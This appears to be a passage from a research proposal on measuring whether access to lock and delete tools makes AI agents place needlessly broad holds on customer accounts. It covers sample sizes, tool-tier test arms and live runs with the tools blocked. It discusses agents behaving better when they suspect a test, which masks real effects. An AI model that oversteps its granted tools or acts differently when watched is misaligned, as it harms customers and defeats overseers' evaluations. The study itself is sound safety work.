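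To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² ≈ 430 runs.

The 12 arms would need about 5,200 runs for each model, or about 430 per arm. Showing that the tool matters *more* when something blocks the agent would take about 730 runs per arm if the rate is 5% in the other three arms of the comparison. The runs should use many different complaints, since repeating one complaint 430 times would mostly measure how the agent handles that complaint. The runs should be affordable, since the ToolPrivBench rerun cost about $118 for 13,600 runs on commercial services, though longer tasks would cost more.

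A fifth tool set, with the mild tools and referral but no way to obtain stronger tools, would test withholding them entirely. It would add about 1,300 runs, and it may be the most useful arm for a company deciding whether to withhold stronger tools or release them in steps.

Agents' suspicion that they are being tested could hide a real effect. A delete tool next to a broken ledger looks like a trap, so agents given the tool may suspect a test more often and behave better. Suppose an agent that believes its task is real places a broad hold in 5% of runs without the delete tool and 10% with it, while an agent that suspects a test does so in 1% of runs either way. If agents suspect a test in 10% of runs without the tool and 60% with it, researchers will see a rate of 4.6% in both arms and conclude that the tool makes no difference. The same bias could make releasing tools in steps look better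 than it is, if formal messages about tiers and refusals make the task seem artificial.

Researchers could look for signs of suspicion in the agent's reasoning and report them for each arm. Asking the agent beforehand whether it is in a test is a worse option, because the question itself seemed to make Claude Opus 4 more careful. Leaving out runs where the agent is suspicious would create a new bias, since the remaining runs might differ between arms in other ways. Starting from real customer cases, as Lim and Neo did with real coding sessions, should make the test harder to recognise.

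A company could go further and run part of the experiment on live complaints. It would list the lock and delete tools for a randomly chosen set of cases, have software block every call to them, and compare the holds that agents placed before their first blocked call. The severe tools could not affect customers, but a needlessly broad hold still could unless an employee checked it first.
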